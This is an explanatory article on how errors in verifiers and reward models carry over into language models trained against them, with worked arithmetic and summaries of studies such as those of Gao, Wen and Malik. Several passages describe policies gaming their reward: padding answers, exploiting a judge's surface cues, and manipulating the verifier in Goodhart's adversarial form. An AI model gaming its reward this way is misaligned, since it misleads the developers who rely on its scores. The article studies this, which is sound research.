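# How verifier errors shape the models trained against them

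## The search, verify and feedback loop, and the claim about verifiers

A large language model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then improve it on particular tasks by having it write answers, scoring them, and using the scores to adjust the model. Whatever does the scoring is called a verifier. It can be a short program that compares an answer with an answer key, a suite of tests for computer code, a second language model, or a person. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). A policy can be thought of as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

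The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. For tasks with checkable answers, many developers have since replaced the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

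Verifiers make mistakes. A program can reject a right answer because of its format, and a language-model judge can accept a wrong answer that reads well. In RLVR, the scores are the only information about correctness that reaches the policy, so a mistake in the scores can produce a lasting behavior in the trained model.

Work on this topic now often borrows its three-part description of the loop from *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Search means sampling candidate answers from the policy, verify means scoring them, and feedback means using the scores to improve the model's output, either by changing the model or by choosing among its answers.

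### One prompt through the loop

Suppose the prompt is "A pump moves 12 litres of water a minute. How long does it need to move 2,160 litres?" and the answer key lists "180 minutes". In the search stage, the policy produces four answers: "180 minutes", "3 hours", "18 minutes" and "216 minutes". The first two are correct.

A simple rule then compares each answer with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Only "180 minutes" gets a 1. The rule can't convert units, so "3 hours" gets the same 0 as the two wrong answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of units to illustrate what hand-written rules miss. Its other example is 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle.

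The true reward is the score the designers intend, which for the four answers is 1, 1, 0, 0. The verifier reward is the score the verifier gives, which is 1, 0, 0, 0. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects, here one in two. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here zero. A lenient judge that accepted the correct "3 hours" but also the wrong "18 minutes" would have no false negatives and a false positive rate of one half.

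Designers have to decide what the true reward measures. As Gupta and Joshi point out, if they want valid reasoning and not just a right final number, then a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. Experiments also need a way to compute the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and called the smaller models' scores the "proxy" reward. Many later papers use "gold" and "proxy" for true and verifier reward.

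### What can serve as a verifier

Gupta and Joshi sort automatic verifiers by what they do with an answer. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for example by testing a program with unit tests or checking a proof with a proof assistant. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer, whether or not they were trained to do so. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds checks for constraints such as a required output format. Developers also combine these types. Huang and colleagues, for example, built a hybrid that consults a language model only when the rules have rejected an answer.

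In Guan and colleagues' scheme, verifiers also differ in the feedback they give, which may be a bare accept or reject, a numerical score, a ranking or a written critique. They may judge single tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), steps of reasoning or whole answers. People can do all of this, but they are too slow and expensive to score every sample in a training run, so automatic verifiers do it instead.

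### Four ways to use the scores

In best-of-n, the simplest form of feedback, the system samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of answers that reach the user without changing the model.

In fine-tuning on accepted answers, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers discard the answers that the verifier rejected and train the policy to imitate the rest. When the simple rule rejects "3 hours", that answer is only missing from the training data, but when the lenient judge accepts "18 minutes", developers train the policy to imitate it.

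Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also uses rejections. It raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. A value model, a second network that developers train alongside the policy, predicts the expected score. The difference between the actual and expected scores is the answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and computation.

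The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Write μ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation. An answer i with reward r_i then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The simple rule's rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table compares these advantages with those that a perfect verifier and the lenient judge would give.

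| Answer | Perfect verifier | Simple rule | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes (correct) | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 3 hours (correct) | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 18 minutes (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 216 minutes (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

With the simple rule, GRPO penalizes the correct answer "3 hours" as much as the wrong answer "216 minutes". A false negative therefore does more harm here than in fine-tuning on accepted answers, where it only wastes a sample. With the lenient judge, GRPO rewards the wrong answer "18 minutes" as much as the two correct answers.

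The size of an answer's advantage depends on how rare acceptance is. Mroueh shows that with 0/1 rewards the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for an accepted answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a rejected one, where p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. If the verifier accepts just one answer of 64, that answer's advantage is √63, or about 7.9, so a lone false positive on a hard prompt gets a large weight. If the verifier accepts all the answers or none of them, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

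PPO and GRPO usually come with a brake. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting or reference policy π_ref:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose training raises the accepted share of answers from 25% to 75% without changing the proportions among accepted answers or among rejected ones. The divergence is then 0.75 × ln 3 − 0.25 × ln 3, or about 0.55. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. PPO, as applied to language models, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts the penalty in the objective, weighted by a coefficient β.

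Optimisation is limited because the verifier reward and the true reward can diverge. Overoptimisation is further optimisation that raises the verifier reward while the true reward falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the policy maximises the proxy (verifier) reward within a fixed KL budget, and increasing that budget beyond some point lowers the gold (true) reward.

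### Where the claim comes from

In their survey's section on the verify stage, Guan and colleagues write that verifiers' quality and robustness "directly impact the performance of the downstream policy", meaning the model that the loop produces. This comes close to saying that a better verifier makes a better model. They don't test the claim with an experiment of their own. They support it with one citation, to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by Xueru Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), which shares seven authors with the survey.

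The citation is easy to misread because the survey's bibliography includes another paper from the same year by a different Wen. That paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), studied human raters under time pressure and found that training made models more convincing to them but not more often correct. Xueru Wen and colleagues asked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well a policy performs after optimisation against it, and found only a weak positive relation.

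This only weakly supports "directly impact", and Guan and colleagues seem aware of that. Later in the survey, under open questions about verifier design, they cite the same paper for "only weak correlations" between the usual measures of a verifier and downstream results.

The two uses of the paper are compatible if they concern different things. One is the causal claim that changing the verifier changes the policy, and the other is that the number people normally report for a verifier does little to predict the resulting policy. A verifier's faults might matter a great deal even if the standard test doesn't identify the ones that matter. But the causal claim alone doesn't justify choosing verifiers by their accuracy. That also requires more accurate verifiers to produce better policies, and the cited evidence for this is weak.

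### The argument in premises

The causal statement does not need the citation. It has a short argument behind it:

1. Feedback makes the answers that the verifier accepts more likely.
2. The verifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.
3. So the policy takes on some of the verifier's errors.

For best-of-n, the first premise follows from arithmetic. If the verifier accepts a quarter of the policy's answers, one sample yields an accepted answer 25% of the time, and the best of four does so 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the time. For GRPO with 0/1 rewards, Mroueh proves that the probability of acceptance settles above the reference policy's, under the idealised assumption that each round of training finds the best possible policy for its objective. Mroueh calls this the probability of success, but the proof does not require the verifier to be right. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO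 amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Few people would dispute the second premise. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal. It also reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps, are wrong, even though trained annotators labeled them carefully.

Mroueh's solution allows a rough calculation of how much of the verifier's error the policy inherits. In it, each round multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, and that of every rejected answer by a smaller one. Suppose the verifier accepts 25% of the starting policy's answers, of which 20 percentage points are correct answers and 5 are false positives. With β set to 1, which restrains the policy much more than the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the accepted share settles at about 81%. False positives still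 make up a fifth of the accepted answers, so they grow from 5% of all answers to about 16%.

The policy has also become much better at the task, because the correct accepted answers have grown from 20% to about 65%. The argument therefore establishes that verifier errors pass into the policy, but not whether the policy ends up better or worse than it began, or than it would have been with another verifier. That depends largely on whether false positives keep a constant share of the accepted answers. They must in the idealised solution, but in actual training the policy learns general habits rather than a separate probability for each answer, so a wrong answer that is easier to produce than a right one might displace it.

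### Quality and robustness

Here the two nouns in the survey's sentence come apart. Quality is how often the verifier is right on a fixed set of answers. Robustness is whether it stays right while a policy optimises against it. If V is the verifier's verdict and r* the true reward, both are versions of the same quantity:

$$\text{quality} = \Pr_{y\sim D}\left[V(y)=r^*(y)\right], \qquad \text{accuracy at step } t = \Pr_{y\sim \pi_t}\left[V(y)=r^*(y)\right]$$

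The first number uses answers from a dataset D collected in advance, and the second uses answers from the policy after t steps of training. With a robust verifier, the second number stays high as t grows, even though the policy is moving towards whatever the verifier accepts.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set can differ greatly from its accuracy on the answers a policy learns to produce in training. For example, a judge might accept any answer that opens with a certain phrase. If one in 10,000 test answers opens that way, the flaw lowers the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if training then teaches the policy to open every answer with the phrase, the judge accepts everything, and its accuracy falls to the share of answers that are correct. Huang and colleagues report a milder version of this gap in mathematics, where some verifiers with higher accuracy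 on a fixed set were easier to exploit in training.

Measuring robustness requires a different procedure, in which someone searches for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, treats the false positives from such a search as showing where a policy trained on the verifier will move. Nobody in robotics had yet run such a search against a learned verifier. All the agreement rates in the survey came from candidates that hadn't been chosen to fool the verifier.

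## Verifier accuracy and how well it predicts the trained policy

A reward model's scores have no natural cut-off between right and wrong, so developers usually measure its accuracy on pairs of answers. They collect N prompts, each with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and count how often the reward model r scores the better one higher:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

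The term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. In the pump question, a reward model that scores "3 hours" at 2.1 and "18 minutes" at 2.0 gets the pair right, and scores of 9 and −4 would count the same. Every pair also has the same weight, however often the policy writes such answers.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

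Xueru Wen and colleagues tested whether this number predicts how a policy turns out. They needed verifiers of varying accuracy and a true reward they could compute, and they got both from one set of ten reward models. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on preference pairs pooled from eight public datasets (112,400 pairs, with 7,052 of them held back for validation). The models differed only in the share of training pairs whose labels the researchers had flipped, so that the worse answer was marked as better. Any pair flipped at a lower share was also flipped at every higher share, so the training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped disagree on 15% of the pairs.

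Each of the ten reward models then served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as verifiers, for a total of 90 combinations. A verifier's accuracy is how often it ranks a pair in the same order as the model used as the true reward.

The researchers took their prompts from RewardBench, a widely used collection in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. After removing duplicates, they had 2,733 prompts. They measured verifier accuracy on RewardBench's own answers and then optimised a policy, again Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same prompts. For best-of-n they sampled 1,280 answers to each prompt, which is a KL divergence of about 6.2 by the earlier formula. For PPO they set the KL penalty to zero.

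### The normalised drop ratio

Raw rewards from different reward models aren't comparable, because each model has its own scale. Wen and colleagues therefore express a policy's gain as a share of the gain it could have made. Write J for a policy's average true reward, π₀ for the starting policy, π for the policy optimised against the verifier and π* for one optimised against the true reward with the same settings. The normalised drop ratio is

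$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the starting policy averages a true reward of 1.0. Training on the true reward raises it to 3.0, and training on the verifier raises it to 2.5. The ratio is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, so training on the verifier produced three quarters of the gain from training on the true reward. If training on the verifier left the average at 1.0, the ratio would be 0, and if it lowered the average to 0.6, the ratio would be −0.2.

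A higher ratio is better, even though the paper calls it "policy regret" and regret normally means a loss. The paper formally defines regret as how far a policy falls short of the best one within a fixed KL budget. Nobody can compute that best policy for a language model, so Wen and colleagues substituted the ratio and kept the name. A positive correlation between accuracy and regret in their results therefore means that more accurate verifiers tended to produce better policies.

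### Whether the correlation is weak

Wen and colleagues report four measures of how well accuracy predicts the ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (correlation of ranks) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson (correlation of values) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall (agreement over pairs) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate verifier's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

A rank correlation of 0.75 is stronger than "weak", the word in the paper's abstract, suggests, and even 0.61 is respectable. The Kendall figures are the easiest to interpret. Leaving ties aside, the more accurate of two verifiers produces the better policy in (1 + τ)/2 of the comparisons, which is 83% for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% for picking a verifier at random.

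They would still often miss the best one. For the last row, the researchers took the most accurate verifier for each choice of true reward, found where its policy ranked among the nine, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. A score of 1 would mean that the most accurate verifier always produced the best policy, and picking at random would score about 0.31. PPO's score of 0.517 is close to the 0.5 it would get if the most accurate verifier's policy always came second.

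It is also unclear how reliable the PPO figures are, because the 90 combinations reuse only ten trained policies, one for each reward model. Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty with the same reward models. With no penalty, the rank correlation was 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment, so a difference of 0.1 means little here. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, the correlation was 0.669 and 0.627, perhaps because the penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started. But the mean reciprocal rank fell steadily from 0.516 to 0.375 as the penalty grew, so accuracy became a worse guide to which verifier was best.

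A correlation also depends on how different the verifiers are. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues used best-of-n to test two sets of reward models that differed in other ways. One set used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other used a single architecture, with each reward model trained on a larger share of the same data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, and they suggest that its reward models were too similar in accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a decent guide to the overall order of these verifiers but a poor guide for choosing between close rivals. Developers often face that choice, since they are usually comparing a few good candidates.

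### Changing the test set

Wen and colleagues also looked for a measure of accuracy that would predict better. Testing the verifier on answers from the policy's own model made no consistent difference, even though those are the answers it will have to score. Answers from that model, Llama-3-8B, gave rank correlations of 0.644 for best-of-n and 0.648 for PPO, while answers from three other models gave 0.680 to 0.703 for best-of-n and 0.527 to 0.603 for PPO. For best-of-n, RewardBench's original mixture of answers did better than any of them.

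The rank of the answers mattered more. The researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by true reward, then built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down, and for PPO when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, until most of its answers are already good by the true reward and a verifier that can only tell good from bad is not much use. If so, a test set should resemble what the policy will write late in training, which is hard to arrange before training starts.

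How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the prompts, though less consistently. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.244 to 0.343 for accuracy on the other categories (two kinds of chat, code and safety). With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and outcome on mathematics was only 0.145. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because they all update the same model. They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. As the share of rewritten prompts grew, the rank correlation for PPO kept falling, while best-of-n was less affected by rewording.

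The researchers suggest collecting more answers to each prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, and accuracy over all ten correlated at 0.656 with the best-of-n outcome and 0.671 with the PPO outcome, compared with 0.635 and 0.642 for a single pair. These gains are smaller than the spread between repeated draws of the single-pair test set (about 0.04). For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Because labels cost money, the researchers also simulated error-prone annotators who could make only a fixed number of comparisons. Extra answers per prompt then still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant benefit for PPO.

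Expected calibration error, a common alternative, predicted the outcome poorly, with a correlation of 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. The gap between two answers' scores implies a probability that the first answer is better, and expected calibration error measures how far such probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The weak correlation makes sense for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score would make a well-calibrated reward model overconfident without changing which answer best-of-n picks.

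### Equal accuracy, different overoptimisation

If a verifier's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the verifier reward was real, by a formula that Wen and colleagues derive. Their best-of-n results include outliers that don't fit the formula, so some of the verifiers' errors probably weren't noise of this kind.

As n grew, the true reward hardly fell under any verifier when it was measured by the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it eventually declined under nearly every verifier when it was measured by the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Verifiers with similar accuracy appear in both settings, so accuracy could not have predicted which policies would be overoptimised.

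Pairwise accuracy can't be enough in this design because it is symmetric. If model A agrees with model B on 80% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 80% of pairs. But using A as the verifier when B is the truth can go well even if the reverse goes badly, and the same accuracy can't correctly predict both outcomes when they differ. The paper's charts of the normalised drop ratio show no obvious symmetry, with more extreme values under PPO.

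The design has two limits that make the results less representative of practice. First, the true reward is itself a reward model, with the same base model and nearly the same training data as the verifiers. If all ten share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, an answer that exploits it counts as good. Real overoptimisation could therefore be worse than this experiment can detect.

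Second, the verifiers differ only in randomly flipped labels, which make a reward model less reliable without biasing its mistakes in a chosen direction. Two real reward models may have the same accuracy while one makes scattered errors and the other consistently overrates confident-sounding nonsense. The experiment never varies how exploitable the errors are while holding accuracy fixed, so it can't separate their effects. In a small check with real verifiers, Wen and colleagues took open-source reward models, used each to pick the best of 32 answers, and had GPT-4o grade the results on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Higher RewardBench scores again went with better results, but reward models with similar scores again gave different ones.

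### Best-of-n against PPO in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test, using real tasks instead of a simulated true reward. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five domains, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

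For best-of-n, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following, and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The researchers deliberately generated the answers with a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice mattered less and the results were less informative. The 0.87 therefore applies when the answers vary enough in quality for the choice to matter.

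The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's score over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones built from Tulu | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
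| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

In the first group, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made no visible difference to the trained policy. All nine policies finished close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains on the preference pairs without a reward model. The weak group includes models that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preferences. The worst of these usually preferred wrong answers, and training against it lowered the policy's score by 16 points.

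Most surprisingly, the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model share a base model and differ only in their later training. A smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share its lineage with the policy, and they advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They establish the pattern but not its cause. One possible cause is the spread of a reward model's scores, which barely affects results on their benchmark.

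Across all 17 reward models, the listed scores give a rank correlation of about 0.79 for best-of-n and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is higher, at 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1, so including one very poor verifier can make accuracy look much more predictive.

These figures may also overstate how well the verifiers work. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues train with various settings and report the checkpoint that scores best on the nine tasks. If a policy improved and then got worse through overoptimisation, the table would show only the improvement. A developer without a trusted measure of the true reward could not choose when to stop training as reliably.

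The original RewardBench has the same problem. The three Llama-based models scored 88.6 to 89.3 on it and the nine good Tulu-based ones scored 76.2 to 85.9, so choosing by score would also have picked the wrong group for PPO.

### Reward models with different origins

Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 for PPO with reward models that were near-copies of each other. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families three times with each reward model, using a policy gradient method called RLOO. They measured both accuracy and improvement against a further reward model, ArmoRM, which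 served as the true reward.

The two experiments differ in their training method, prompts and policies, so the gap has several possible causes. But both used a reward model as the ground truth, and Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they trained on, which should have made it a better predictor. The most likely explanation is that real reward models differ in more ways than label flipping can imitate.

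Shang and colleagues also tried a looser measure of accuracy. It ignores a misordered pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average verifier reward, because training will tend to make that answer less likely anyway. The measure has to be recomputed for each policy. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two equally accurate judges. Both are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers.

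| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each judge, and the verifier reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed.

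Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the last three rows of the table. A judge may correctly prefer a kind reply to a cold one, but for an unsound reason, such as the kind reply's bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points without being kind. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were unsound by comparing them with reference explanations it had written or compiled itself.

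Comparing two judges can't confirm this explanation, since they also differ in size and training. Lai and colleagues found more support for it in a second experiment, where they trained new judges from the same starting models. They rewarded some judges for any correct verdict and others only when the reasoning was also sound. Policies trained with the second group did better in every area tested. However, those judges were also somewhat more accurate on some benchmarks, so better reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

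Developers have seen the same problem outside controlled comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a policy that scored better on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

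### Judges that have a reference answer

All these experiments concern preferences, where the verifier has no answer key. In RLVR it usually has one. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. Such a verifier can accept or reject each answer separately, so the natural measure is single-answer accuracy, the share of answers it judges correctly.

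High accuracy can be misleading when most of the policy's answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, and the policy gets a hard prompt right 10% of the time. Of all the policy's answers, 9.5% are right and accepted, while 4.5% are wrong and accepted, so about a third of the answers the verifier rewards are wrong. If the verifier were only 60% accurate, 86% of the answers it rewards would be wrong, barely below the 90% among all the policy's answers.

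## How selecting by a flawed score magnifies its errors

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the verifier overrates it. The highest-scoring answer out of many usually scores well for both reasons, and the more answers there are to choose from, the more the verifier tends to overrate the one selected.

Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with only 12 million parameters chose among a policy's answers, and a much larger reward model supplied the true reward.

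| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Verifier reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model picked the right answer out of ten, but expanding the set to a hundred added a bad answer that it greatly overrated. (The large reward model makes mistakes too, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.) Results on single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a pattern.

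### Noise that shrinks the gain

In the simplest model, which Wen and colleagues use, the verifier reward V is the true reward r* plus an independent error z. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their variances are σ_r² and σ². Suppose an answer scores v. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one is proportional to the observed value of the other, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. The covariance of r* and V is σ_r², because z is independent of r*. So

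$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid V = v] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}\, v$$

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. It is the same at every score, so it applies to any mixture of scores that optimisation produces.

Suppose both variances are 1, so the real share is one half. The standard deviation of V is then √2, and the highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 answers therefore has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 answers, the average rises to 4.58, with 2.29 from each. Both the true reward and the error in the top score grow as the number of answers increases.

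Wen and colleagues calculate the link between pairwise accuracy and the real share numerically, but it has a closed form. For two answers, plot the difference in true reward on one axis and the difference in error on the other, each divided by its standard deviation. Every direction from the origin is then equally likely. The verifier misorders the pair when the difference in error has the opposite sign to the difference in true reward and outweighs it. This happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle θ whose tangent is σ/σ_r. The accuracy is therefore 1 − θ/π, and since the real share equals cos²θ,

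$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the apparent gain | Gain compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The last column gives the best-of-n gain with the noisy verifier as a fraction of the gain with a perfect one. This fraction is the square root of the real share, the proportion of the score's variance that comes from true quality. For example, if quality and error have equal variances, choosing the best of 16 answers with a perfect verifier would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average. The noisy verifier would raise it by 1.25, or 71% as much.

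Wen and colleagues call the real share the "degree of overoptimization". This name is confusing because a higher share is better and the true reward never falls in this model. A developer who optimised harder would still gain something, but less than expected.

### When the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided its effects into four kinds, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models.

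The shrinkage above is the regressional kind, in which selection favors answers whose scores were raised by noise. In the extremal kind, optimization produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and its scores no longer track quality. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. In the causal kind, the verifier rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the adversarial kind, the policy manipulates the verifier. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones.

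They attribute falls in true reward mainly to the extremal kind, but note that independent noise could also cause a fall if it isn't normally distributed. Suppose true rewards are normal with a variance of 1, and a verifier adds 10 points to a random one in 1,000 answers and scores the rest correctly. It misorders about one pair in 1,000, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives an average true reward of 2.27, close to the 2.51 that a perfect verifier would give. But choosing the best of 1,000 gives only 1.37, because there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has the bonus, and an answer with the bonus is then almost always chosen. The formula for normal noise would have predicted almost no loss at this accuracy.

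### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained verifiers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using either best-of-n or PPO.

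Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count the true reward R from zero at the start. The averages then fit two formulas, whose coefficients a and b depend on the verifier and the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the best n for some verifier were 19, for example, the gain would fall to zero at an n of about 8,000. It takes such a large increase in n because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

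Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

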